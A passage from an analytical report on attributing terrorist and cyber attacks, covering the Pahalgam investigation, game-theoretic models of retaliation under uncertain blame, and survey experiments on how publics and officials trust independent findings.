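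The NIA says it decoded messages between the gunmen and Jatt. According to Hindustan Times' *Pahalgam attack*, chats on two of the phones show Jatt giving directions, and screenshots from a mapping app show coordinates near the meadow. Xiaomi's Indian arm supplied data indicating that both phones had been sold in Pakistan. The two local men also told investigators that the gunmen were Pakistanis from LeT, though both local men were under arrest when the NIA reported this.

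In July 2026 the agency added charges against Hafiz Saeed, LeT's founder. A court in Jammu issued a warrant for him, and India TV News' *Hafiz Saeed to face 'trial in absentia' in Pahalgam attack case* (2026) says proceedings to try him in his absence will follow. The gunmen are dead and the alleged planners are in Pakistan, so a court may never hear a serious challenge to this evidence.

If the phone records are genuine, they are strong evidence that LeT's network organised the attack. They are much less informative about the Pakistani state's role. The NIA alleges a conspiracy by Pakistan, but the evidence in these reports points to a militant commander, not to an official or an intelligence officer. Pakistan may have ordered the attack, known about it and let it happen, or merely left LeT free to operate.

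In a letter to India dated 16 October 2025, five UN human rights experts wrote that India had disclosed no credible evidence that Pakistan's government had sent the attackers, as Dawn reported when the letter became public in December. They also challenged the legality of the strikes. Pakistan's president praised their "findings" in *President welcomes UN human rights experts' findings on India's actions* (2025), but the experts had not investigated the massacre. Nukta, a Pakistani news site, correctly calls their text an "allegation letter", a formal message that puts concerns to a government. They wrote it two months before the NIA filed its charges.

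Both governments have treated UN documents as verdicts in their favour. The sanctions monitors' report of July 2025 counted five attackers, whereas the NIA counts three gunmen. The monitors also reported the views of individual states without choosing between them. One state said that the attack could not have happened without LeT's support. Another said that TRF and LeT were the same, and a third rejected both views and said that LeT was defunct.

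The monitors' next report, in February 2026, added only that three people "allegedly involved" had died on 28 July, as quoted in Business Standard's *UNSC notes Pak-based terror group JeM's reported link to Red Fort blast* (2026). An Indian spokesman was pleased that the monitors had taken India's "inputs" into account. Business Today's *UNSC says Pakistan hand in Red Fort attack that killed 15 people* (2026) said in its headline that the Security Council accepted Islamabad's role in Pahalgam, but the monitors' report contained no such finding.

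### India's policy since the ceasefire

Modi called the ceasefire a pause and said that India would answer future attacks without distinguishing between militants and their sponsors, by which he meant Pakistan. Crisis Group describes this as a doctrine of striking Pakistan after every terrorist attack and urges India to drop it. Because the doctrine in effect treats each attack as an act of war by Pakistan, an inquiry into whether Pakistani officials had ordered an attack would have little influence on India's decision. India would strike even if they had not. Pakistan's military has warned that it would retaliate in kind.

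Under this policy, India still has to know which group carried out an attack. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least 11 people. The UN monitors' February report mentioned a reported link to Jaish-e-Mohammed, which is based in Pakistan. Their August 2026 report said the bombing had been "officially attributed" to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Red Fort Attack 'Officially Attributed' to Al-Qaeda's AQIS*. The February report had placed that branch in south-eastern Afghanistan. By August the NIA had charged ten people it linked to an affiliate of the branch, as Outlook India notes. The monitors mostly repeat what governments tell them, so the second attribution may not be final either. But if India had bombed Jaish-e-Mohammed's camps because of the first, it would probably have hit the wrong group.

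## A model of retaliation when blame is uncertain

A government that strikes on early evidence may hit the wrong group, as India might have done after the Red Fort bombing, but one that waits for certainty may never respond. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this choice. The models leave out much of what influences real governments, but they show when better evidence leads to restraint and when it leads to force.

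### The retaliation threshold

Suppose a government gains b from striking the guilty party, because the strike disrupts further attacks or discourages other attackers. It loses c from striking an innocent party, and doing nothing is worth zero. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, a strike is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds c/(b + c). If the loss from a mistaken strike is three times the gain from a correct one, the government should strike only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

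An inquiry affects this decision only if it can move p across the threshold. In an example with invented numbers, an inquiry blames a guilty suspect nine times in ten and an innocent one twice in ten, and otherwise clears the suspect. A correct strike is worth 1 and a mistaken one is worth −3.

A government that starts out 80 percent sure would strike if there were no inquiry. In 100 such cases, the suspect is guilty in 80 and innocent in 20. The inquiry wrongly clears 8 of the guilty suspects and correctly clears 16 of the innocent ones. A cleared suspect is guilty in 8 cases out of 24, or 33 percent, so the government does not strike. A government that starts out 60 percent sure would not strike if there were no inquiry. But if the inquiry blames the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to 87 percent and the government strikes.

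| In 100 cases | Government 80 percent sure | Government 60 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes without an inquiry | 100 | 0 |
| Strikes after an inquiry | 76 | 62 |
| Strikes on the innocent without an inquiry | 20 | 0 |
| Strikes on the innocent after an inquiry | 4 | 8 |

Both governments do better on average by their own accounting, but the inquiry reduces the use of force only in the first case.

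Waiting also carries risks, such as another attack in the meantime. For the government that is 80 percent sure, striking at once is worth 0.2 on average and waiting for the inquiry is worth 0.6, so it should wait unless the expected harm from delay exceeds 0.4. India claimed to face this kind of risk in May 2025.

Delay can also make a strike less useful, because militants leave their camps. Suppose the value of a correct strike falls from 1 to 0.4 during the inquiry. The threshold then rises from 75 to 88 percent. The government that started at 60 percent never strikes, because even a finding of guilt leaves it below the new threshold. For the government that started at 80 percent, waiting is now worth 0.17, less than the 0.2 it gets from striking at once, so it strikes before the inquiry begins.

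An alliance can reduce mistakes by requiring several members to agree before it retaliates. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) compares voting rules for this decision. Suppose each of four allies recognises a real attack 80 percent of the time and wrongly sees an attack in 20 percent of cases where there was none. If three votes are needed, the alliance responds to 82 percent of real attacks and retaliates by mistake in under 3 percent of cases without an attack. In Aambø's simulations of four-member alliances, leaving the decision to one country did worst, and a simple majority was usually the best threshold. But the calculation assumes that the allies judge independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in practice. Most of the foreign governments that endorsed the Cheonan finding share intelligence with one another, so their agreement was weaker evidence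 than the same number of independent judgments would have been.

### Why one aggressive attacker emboldens the others

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) makes the probability of guilt depend partly on how the suspects behave, whereas the simple rule takes it as given. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much he would gain from it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the choice of target or the style of the malicious code. The defender never retaliates if the signal is "business as usual", but after any other signal it can retaliate against one or more suspects.

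The defender loses more from an attack than it can recover by retaliating. Retaliation gives the defender a benefit, but the defender also incurs a penalty of 1 if the suspect is innocent. It therefore retaliates only when the benefit exceeds the probability that the suspect is innocent, which is the simple threshold in different notation. A potential attacker compares its gain from attacking with the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation. It may face some risk even if it doesn't attack, because the defender can make mistakes.

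The model separates misidentification from false alarms, in which the defender perceives an attack when there was none, and from detection failures, in which the defender misses a real attack.

Suppose the evidence fits two suspects equally well. If they attack equally often, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. If the first starts to attack four times as often as the second, the same evidence makes the first 80 percent likely to be guilty and the second only 20 percent. The second attacker then runs less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more often too. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. If it concentrates on the worst offenders and ignores the rest, the rest can attack while suspicion falls mainly on the worst offenders.

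This does not lead to an endless spiral, because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If all the suspects doubled their attacks, each would be at least as suspect as before and face at least as much retaliation. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by being the only one to change.

In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate others. He prefers to imitate suspects who are aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender finds evidence against them most convincing. Investigators therefore have to be careful when the evidence points neatly to the usual suspect, since a forger would want to leave the same evidence.

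### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

In the model, whether better attribution deters attacks depends on which mistakes the defender corrects. The first four changes below never increase attacks, but the last two can.

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Fewer | Each alarm is more likely to mean a real attack, so the defender is readier to respond |
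| Better detection of attacks that point only to the real attacker | Fewer | That attacker faces more retaliation, and the evidence against the others stays as strong |
| Better detection of all attacks, with identification unchanged | Fewer | Real attacks make up a larger share of alarms |
| Missing attacks that it would have detected but not blamed on the culprit | Fewer | These attacks no longer confuse the evidence against other suspects |
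| Better detection of attacks that are hard to identify | Possibly more | The new detections confuse the evidence against other suspects |
| Conclusive proof in some cases | Possibly more | Ordinary evidence looks weaker when the proof is missing |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger of hard-to-identify attacks with a hypothetical case in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, but never the reverse. Iran is 76 percent sure when the evidence points to Israel and completely sure when it points to Saudi Arabia, so it retaliates in both cases. Israel uses 80 percent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses half.

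Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating when it sees such evidence, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. A larger share of the attacks that look Israeli now come from Saudi Arabia, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

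The second danger can arise even with a single suspect. In another invented case, North Korea takes a quarter of its chances to attack the United States, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of its alarms. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of the attacks. When they don't find it, they think a false alarm is more likely, so the United States retaliates after only a third of the alarms without the snippet. North Korea then takes a third of its chances to attack. An inquiry could have a similar effect if it once produced a confession or a captured weapon and governments came to expect such proof every time.

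These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, so a secret improvement cannot embolden them. The results also concern how many attacks occur, but an inquiry usually begins after an attack, when better information only makes retaliation more accurate. A standing investigative body that attackers knew about could therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence, while an inquiry set up after an attack can affect the response to that attack and perhaps the likelihood of later ones.

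### Promising in advance how to respond

A defender that decides after an attack weighs only the gains and risks of retaliating for that attack. If it can commit itself beforehand, for example through a military doctrine, it can also consider the attacks that its threat will prevent. In the model, every attacker then attacks less often than before or equally often.

The best binding policy increases retaliation after some signals but not all. In one of the paper's examples, a defender without a binding policy retaliates half the time, whether the signal is strong or weak. With the best policy, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after a strong signal and never after a weak one. This threat deters so many attacks that most of the remaining weak signals are false alarms. Baliga and colleagues use this result to criticise proposals to hold a government responsible for every cyberattack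 from its territory. India's doctrine of answering every terrorist attack with a strike on Pakistan is open to similar criticism.

A government that promised to act only on an inquiry's firm findings would come closer to the policy the model supports, but it would find it harder to hold back after a finding of guilt. The promise also has to be credible. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines a defender whose claims about its ability to retaliate cannot be checked. In some equilibria these claims deter the attacker, but in another they lure the attacker into attacking more, which benefits the defender.

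Having a milder weapon for retaliation can also weaken deterrence. A defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one, and attackers who expect this have less to fear. Adding a harsher weapon never increases attacks in the model by Baliga and colleagues, but they acknowledge that the model leaves out some dangers, such as making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

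### When a third party is believed

In the worked example, the government knew how often the inquiry made mistakes and had no reason to suspect it of lying. A real third party may want a particular outcome and so have a reason to lie. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly for mediators, who tell each side how willing the other is to fight. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) treats mediators' messages as "cheap talk", meaning that sending them has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, so they are credible only if the sender has no reason to lie.

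After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned the Argentine leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he had reason to give the same warning even if Britain was bluffing. During NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic believed the Russians because they were on his side and would have told him if he could safely hold out. Kydd also notes a rival view that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims and that the invasion threat mattered little.

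A neutral mediator who only wants to avoid war also has Haig's problem. Each side concedes more if it thinks the other will fight, so this mediator would tell each side that the other will fight, whether or not that was true. In an earlier version of the paper, Kydd (2002) calculated that a credible mediator must favour the listener, but not so strongly that she would always tell it to hold firm. He also found that a mediator who is believed can make war more likely. A government that would have conceded a lot out of caution may demand more once it learns that its rival is probably weak, just as an inquiry can lead a hesitant government to strike.

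Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, ask where the mediator's information comes from. In their example, one country makes a final offer over a disputed territory without knowing whether war would harm its rival a little or a lot. A rival that fears war gains by pretending not to, so its statements reveal nothing. It has the same reason to lie to a mediator. Fey and Ramsay prove that a mediator who relies on the parties for information can achieve only what the parties could have achieved by talking directly, whatever her bias or procedure. This assumes that settlements are voluntary and that she cannot offer rewards or make threats.

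A mediator with her own source of information can do better. Fey and Ramsay cite the American envoy Robert Gates, who took US intelligence and the results of war games to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. They also reanalysed data from an earlier study of 688 disputes between states, and found that mediators who passed on information but had no source of their own had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. The mediators did not choose their disputes at random, so this finding is weaker support than the proof.

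Fey and Ramsay also show that a neutral mediator can be credible if she has independent information and no preference between war and peace. This is consistent with Kydd's argument, in which a neutral mediator loses credibility because she wants peace too much. Kydd (2006), a later article on mediators who try to build trust between the parties, adds that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference.

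These models concern a state's willingness to fight rather than its guilt, but much of the reasoning applies to inquiries. Investigators who can test fragments or soil have evidence that does not depend on what the parties tell them, while a commission that only hears the parties' statements may not. If the commissioners are known to want peace above all, the victim has reason to doubt them when they call an attack an accident, but should take them seriously when they find the accused guilty. Investigators who are friendly to the victim are more credible when they clear the accused than when they find it guilty. South Korea would probably have believed its allies if they had cleared North Korea of sinking the Cheonan, but their finding of guilt gave China little reason to change its mind.

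### What the models leave out

The model by Baliga and colleagues ends with the defender's retaliation, so the accused cannot strike back. They suggest that in a fuller model, retaliation against the wrong country could spread a conflict, or could end it if that country could not tell who had hit it. The suspects also cannot communicate with the defender before it decides, so the model leaves out denials, apologies and offers of an inquiry. Guilt in the model depends only on who attacked, but the attacker's identity was never in doubt in the Dogger Bank dispute.

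The simple rule also omits domestic pressure, because it assumes that a government loses nothing by doing nothing. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) includes a loss from inaction, such as a public outcry. In that model the victim is unsure whether public blame will hurt the attacker, but the same loss is easy to add to the retaliation rule. If inaction brings a loss of n, the threshold falls from c/(b + c) to (c − n)/(b + c). In the worked example, a loss of 1 from an outcry lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 percent, so the government that is 60 percent sure now strikes without an inquiry.

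Edwards and colleagues assume that inaction harms the victim at least as much when it knows more about the attacker, because the public asks why a powerful country does not respond to a known attacker. A public finding of guilt could therefore make retaliation more likely, both by increasing the government's certainty and by lowering the certainty it needs before it retaliates. This may be why some victims prefer silence. Edwards and colleagues note that when Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, the Syrian government did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel.

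Face-saving is harder to include, because in these models an outside body can influence a government only by giving it information. In 1904, Britain and Russia stepped back when they agreed to an inquiry, months before it found anything. The cost of inaction can partly explain this, because it falls when a government can tell its public that it is doing something by agreeing to an inquiry. If this reduces the cost of inaction in the example from 1 to zero, the threshold returns to 75 percent, and the government that is 60 percent sure holds back although it has learned nothing about who was guilty.

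## Who believes an independent finding: survey experiments and crisis data

In models of retaliation, people give an outside finding the weight its accuracy deserves. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption with survey experiments, which avoid the selection effect by randomly assigning people different versions of the same story.

### Blame before the investigators report

By the time a fact-finding inquiry reports, people in the attacked country have often already decided who was responsible. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, asked why the victims of an unclaimed attack are often sure of the culprit while people elsewhere, who may have the same information, are not. In December 2019 they had 402 people read about a fictional terrorist attack, and compared how confidently people from the attacked country and people from another country blamed a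 suspect. Respondents also chose the emotion they felt from a short list. The results fitted the explanation that victims are more likely to be angry, and that anger makes people certain and eager to blame someone.

Pischedda and colleagues compare the two groups to a murder victim's family and a jury. Anger affects juries too. In an experiment they cite, mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs became angry, were more likely to convict and felt more certain that the prosecution had enough evidence.

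In surveys cited by Pischedda and colleagues, anger was the most common emotion among Americans just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it still was a year later. This casts some doubt on the idea that an inquiry calms people by taking time. The anger may have eased over that year, but few governments would wait that long for a report.

Americans in a survey experiment were also less supportive of retaliation for a cyberattack when their government was less sure who was behind it. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of invented scenarios that varied in the certainty of attribution, the kind of retaliation and the risk of escalation. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* describes a typical pair, in which intelligence sources might be 70 percent sure that China was behind one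 attack and 40 percent sure that Britain was behind the other. The researchers put the certainty needed for public support at about 60 percent.

Under the simple retaliation rule, a threshold of 60 percent means that the harm of punishing an innocent country is one and a half times the benefit of punishing a guilty one. That is a fairly low threshold for using force, but the responses in the experiment included economic and diplomatic measures, and people might want more certainty before an air strike.

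The threshold also depended on which country was suspected. At 50 percent certainty, respondents leaned more towards retaliating against China than against Britain, and Republicans distinguished more sharply between allies and rivals than Democrats did. Jardine and colleagues attribute this to mental shortcuts. The distinction could also be sensible, since retaliating against an ally would do the United States more harm and Americans have good reason to doubt that Britain attacked them. Either way, an inquiry would need stronger evidence to dissuade the public from punishing a rival than from punishing an ally. The percentages in the experiment came only from government intelligence, so it is unclear whether people would respond the same way to the same figure from an independent body.

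### Answering a denial

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) tested whether an accused government's denials work and whether an international organisation can counter their effect. In September 2024, about 2,800 Americans read a scenario, set five years in the future, in which an unnamed country's troops might have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In one version, the accused government declined to comment. In the others, it denied involvement and blamed separatists in the neighbouring country, admitted the attack but called it defence against states that harbour terrorists, or admitted the attack and called the rules against using force obsolete.

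Some respondents then read that a UN expert body had contradicted the denial, saying that physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed the invasion. Respondents also read a similar story about a government that imprisoned its opponents, and the results combine both stories. Morse and Pratt measured willingness to punish by combining support for four steps: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties and material support for the victims.

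| Accused government's reply | Willingness to punish, compared with no comment | After the UN's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Denies the act | Falls by 0.16 | Returns to the level with no comment |
| Admits it but pleads special circumstances | Falls by 0.28 | Recovers by about 0.10 |
| Admits it and attacks the rule | Falls slightly, within the range of chance | No clear change |

The fall of 0.16 is modest, at a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. Denials worked by making people about 0.3 points less certain, on a five-point scale, that the government had done it. Pleading special circumstances did not change how certain people were, but it made them less outraged.

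The UN experts were therefore persuasive about who had acted but much less so about whether the act was excusable. Many disputes, like the one over the Dogger Bank, are about whether an attack was excusable, so an inquiry that establishes who carried it out may do little to settle them.

Denials reduced willingness to punish by 0.21 in the invasion story and by 0.10 in the human rights story. The difference could be due to chance, but Morse and Pratt suggest that a denial may work better when it names another culprit, which only the denial in the invasion story did. Russia and Syria used this kind of denial over flight MH17 and the gas attacks.

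Morse and Pratt also told some respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias in the past. This made no statistically significant difference to how well the UN's answers worked. In an earlier version of the experiment, it made no consistent difference whether the answer came from UN experts or the Security Council. But one sentence about bias is a milder attack than Russia's long campaign against the chemical weapons inspectors, and the accused government in the experiment had no chance to reply to the UN.

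### Who delivers the finding

Morse and Pratt compared the UN's answers with silence, so the same answers might have worked equally well from any other source. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2022) compared sources directly. They asked Americans to judge claims about who had carried out a cyberattack, and varied whether party politicians, the intelligence community or independent experts endorsed the claims. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how threatening Russia was in cyberspace, but they reacted similarly to expert evaluations. Both groups responded much more favourably to independent experts than to the intelligence community.

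This is good evidence that independence helps, at least with the attacked country's own public. A government whose citizens distrust its intelligence agencies could gain support by asking outsiders to check the agencies' work.

People in countries that belong to neither camp are harder to persuade. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey in October 2024. One group read only that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. The others also read that Russian leaders had been accused of war crimes, either by the United States or by the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court that tries individuals for such crimes. Respondents then rated how likely Russian leaders were to be guilty and said whether their own government should impose sanctions on Russia or send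 aid to Ukraine.

On average, the American accusation lowered both belief in Russian guilt and support for sanctions. The court's accusation had almost no average effect on belief. Respondents in all four countries trusted the court more than they trusted the United States, by 5 points out of 100 in India and 18 in Turkey.

Chaudoin and Lim explain both results with Bayes' rule. Let π be a listener's initial probability that the accused is guilty, and s the share of the source's statements that she expects to be correct. After she hears an accusation, her probability of guilt becomes πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)). If she starts at 50 percent and expects the source to be right eight times in ten, her estimate rises to 80 percent. If she expects it to be right only three times in ten, her estimate falls to 30 percent, because she treats the accusation as evidence of innocence. If she expects it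 to be right half the time, the accusation doesn't change her estimate.

The model predicts that an accusation persuades most when people trust the source and doubt the charge, and backfires most when they distrust the source but already believe the charge. The survey answers followed this pattern. Among people who trusted the court and doubted Russian guilt, its accusation raised belief in that guilt from about 62 to 65 out of 100. Among people who distrusted the court and thought Russia guilty, it lowered belief from 77 to 74. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes is. They largely cancelled out, so the average effect looked like zero. The American accusation lowered belief in the distrustful group by more than four points.

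Making the accusation also changed how much people trusted the accuser. Trust in the court rose by about 1.8 points and trust in the United States fell by about 1.5, although both made the same accusation. The model cannot fully explain this, because it predicts that people who doubt the charge should lose trust in whoever makes it, and even these people did not lose trust in the court. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people assumed the court had weighed evidence under legal procedures. If so, people would trust an institution more for following careful procedures, even if they disliked its conclusion. That would matter for fact-finding inquiries, but the survey did not test this explanation.

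The comparison is also limited because a court and a great power differ in much more than independence, and because the message was an accusation rather than the report of an inquiry. Still, the results fit an earlier experiment by Harlan Cohen and Ryan Powers, which, according to Chaudoin and Lim, found that accusations from the wronged country have weak effects. The results also suggest that a report endorsed mainly by the victim's allies, such as the one on the Cheonan, might make some people in non-aligned countries less convinced.

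Outside a survey, people rarely receive a message on its own. Chaudoin and Lim describe research on a UN General Assembly resolution against the invasion of Ukraine. The resolution reduced approval of Russia's leaders in foreign countries where media coverage of the UN was one-sided, and had less effect where coverage was mixed.

### The public on the accused side

People have more reason to reject a finding when their own country is accused. Krebs (2016), in *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding*, studied this with 2,000 Americans in April 2014. They read an official-looking report about three US Marines in Afghanistan who chased a Taliban fighter into a market after he had killed a comrade. The Marines killed him and four unarmed bystanders. Depending on the version, the report was attributed to the UN, a US military court or a US federal court, and it concluded that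 the Marines had not violated international law, had violated it or had committed war crimes.

Respondents rated the report's accuracy, objectivity and fairness. The legal conclusion divided them along political lines, and the phrase "war crimes" made the report seem less fair. The conclusion also mattered more than respondents' opinion of the institution that issued it. Every version gave the facts in the same words, so the legal label alone changed how credible people found the report.

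Krebs (2020), in *Law Wars*, repeated the test on 1,983 Jewish Israelis in January 2017. In the new scenario, Israeli soldiers chased a Hamas fighter into a West Bank market and killed either four or fourteen bystanders. A report on the killings came from either the office of the UN secretary-general or Israel's defence ministry. It cleared the soldiers, found a violation, found war crimes or reached no conclusion. The combinations of death toll, source and finding made sixteen versions.

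The war crimes label made respondents significantly less willing to believe the information about Palestinian casualties. It tended to make them angry and resentful rather than guilty, and it did not increase their empathy for the victims. Who issued the report also affected its credibility. Krebs had expected Israelis to believe a critical report more readily if it came from their defence ministry, since 81 percent of them trusted the military and few other publics viewed the UN so unfavourably.

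Krebs recommends that wartime investigators leave out legal blame. Her results are a good reason to avoid the words "war crimes" when trying to persuade the accused side, but they are weaker support for saying nothing about blame. In the Israeli version without a judgment, the report said that the evidence was limited and inconclusive. An inquiry that is sure of its facts but has no mandate to assign blame, like the one at Ghouta, would make a different impression. The stories also involved no dispute over who had fired. Readers might resent a report just as much if it said their country had secretly carried out an attack, but that would need its own test.

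Krebs also surveyed only the accused side, but an inquiry has to satisfy the victims too, and they may think a report without blame excuses the killing. Victims can be wary of outside investigators as well. In *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions*, Chapman and Chaudoin (2017) used a survey experiment on the ICC in Kyrgyzstan, which had recently suffered civil violence. They argue that people close to the violence, whether perpetrators or victims, can hesitate to support an investigation.

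People also reject findings for reasons other than labels. Krebs describes the American gunship attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. Four reports appeared within seven months. The UN mission in Afghanistan found that the attack had lasted about an hour and might be a war crime, while the US Central Command found that it had lasted 30 minutes and was not one. Médecins Sans Frontières asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission to investigate. The US military had refused to give the UN mission the information it needed, so the two sides were arguing from different evidence, and softer language would probably not have reconciled them.

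### From belief to support for retaliation

Believing a finding is different from wanting to act on it. For example, Krebs notes that Democrats and Republicans both accepted that American forces had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, but Democrats concluded that the weapons had never existed, and Republicans that Iraq had moved, hidden or destroyed them. Her other American experiment, with 1,000 respondents in December 2013, compared legal and moral condemnations of soldiers' conduct. The legal condemnation did less than the moral one to change attitudes towards holding the soldiers accountable.

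Leal and Musgrave also found that people can believe an attribution without supporting retribution. In their test, Democrats seemed to answer strategically to avoid endorsing a proposal by President Donald Trump, so they may have opposed the policy even though they accepted the attribution.

When independent findings changed what people wanted, they increased support for tougher measures. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, the accused government's statements made people less willing to punish it, and the UN's answers restored some of that willingness. In Chaudoin and Lim's survey, reading the court's accusation raised support for sending Ukraine military aid by 0.22 points on a five-point scale among people who trusted the court and doubted Russian guilt. Sending military aid is a form of escalation, though a much milder one than attacking Russia.

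This result partly reflects what the researchers chose to test. In both experiments, the outside body said the accused was guilty. Neither experiment tested a finding that cleared the accused, which is the case where an inquiry could prevent a mistaken war. Neither measured whether respondents would support their own country striking the accused. Jardine and colleagues did include military responses, but their respondents read about intelligence estimates rather than an inquiry's findings. The surveys therefore provide little evidence on whether an independent report would lead an angry public to give up its demand for a strike.

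Survey experiments provide even less evidence about leaders. Morse and Pratt repeated their experiment in late 2024 with officials they found on LinkedIn, mainly in foreign and defence ministries. They wrote to about 22,000 people, and 285 completed the survey and met the criteria. More than half worked for the US government, and mid-level jobs such as desk officer were the most common. The officials' reactions resembled the public's. UN experts could cancel the effect of a denial but not the effect of a plea of special circumstances.

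Officials from richer and poorer countries may have responded differently. Pleas of special circumstances reduced willingness to punish by three-quarters of a standard deviation among officials from the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, but had no clear effect on officials from poorer countries such as India and Nigeria. Denials showed the reverse pattern. The sample was too small to rule out chance. If the divide is real, an inquiry that establishes who carried out an attack would do more to win over the governments of poorer countries than those of richer ones.

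A desk officer answering a survey is still in a very different position from a president considering a strike. Leaders see secret intelligence, and they may care more about how they can use a finding than about its content, as President McKinley did with the Maine verdict. Public opinion probably affects them mainly by making it politically risky to do nothing.

### UN involvement in real crises

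Unlike surveys, data on past crises show what governments did. In *UN intervention and the duration of international crises*, Beardsley (2012) combined the International Crisis Behavior data, a catalogue of crises between states, with a new record of UN activity. He divided the UN's actions into assurance, diplomatic engagement, military involvement and intimidation. He then estimated how each type of action affected the chance over time that a crisis would end in compromise, victory for one side or stalemate.

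Diplomatic engagement made a compromise more likely in the long run, and crises reached a stalemate much sooner when it was combined with military involvement. But Beardsley found that governments can use diplomacy insincerely, and that diplomacy can increase the risk over time that one side wins outright. India's foreign secretary had the same worry when he called Pakistan's offer of an inquiry a delaying tactic. Military involvement made outright victory less likely, though it could also make compromise seem less urgent. Assurance and intimidation had considerable shortcomings as ways to manage a crisis.

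These results cannot show whether inquiries affect escalation. An inquiry would probably count as diplomatic engagement, but Beardsley's four categories do not separate fact-finding from other diplomacy. His outcomes also do not measure escalation, since a crisis can end in compromise even after a battle. The dispute data that Fey and Ramsay reanalysed concern mediators rather than investigators.

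A study of how inquiries affect escalation would need the date when both sides agreed to an inquiry, the date of the report and a record of military moves in between. Inquiries like the Dogger Bank one have been too few for such a study, and governments under investigation rarely consented to the UN's commissions. Statistics are therefore unlikely to settle the question soon, and the order of events in individual disputes remains the best evidence of how governments behave.

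### Features of an inquiry that raise trust

The experiments give some support to a few choices about how to design an inquiry. Each result comes from a particular audience, and a feature that persuades one audience may not persuade another.

| Feature | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts rather than intelligence agencies judge the attribution | American public, in Leal and Musgrave | Much more favourable response in both parties |
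| An international court rather than a foreign power makes the charge | Public in four non-aligned countries, in Chaudoin and Lim | Less backlash, and trust in the court rises |
| A UN body cites physical evidence and witnesses against a denial | American public and officials of several countries, in Morse and Pratt | The denial stops reducing support for punishment |
| The report avoids the words "war crimes" | Americans and Jewish Israelis judging their own soldiers, in Krebs | The report is more credible |

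The studies in the table leave out much of what diplomats and investigators argue about. None varied whether the accused state had consented to the inquiry or had a seat on the panel, or whether the investigators had visited the site. They also left out chains of custody and the publication of evidence, and the South Korean polls on the Cheonan cannot fill that gap.

Chaudoin and Lim cite research in which European Union decisions increased public support for a policy more when the member governments were unanimous. This is indirect evidence that a unanimous panel would be more convincing than a divided one, though people may judge a finding of fact differently from a policy.

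The accused party's consent is the most important of the untested features, because governments may have to accept delay and a narrower mandate to get it. Researchers could test whether it is worth these concessions by giving two groups the same finding and telling only one that the accused had agreed to the inquiry in advance.

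## Proposals for an international body to attribute cyberattacks

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq for obstructing UN weapons inspectors, hackers broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. Some of the traffic had passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the build-up. An FBI investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli teenager who had coached them. Agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February. Iraq had accepted a deal on inspections two days earlier, so the mistaken suspicion never became a reason for a strike.

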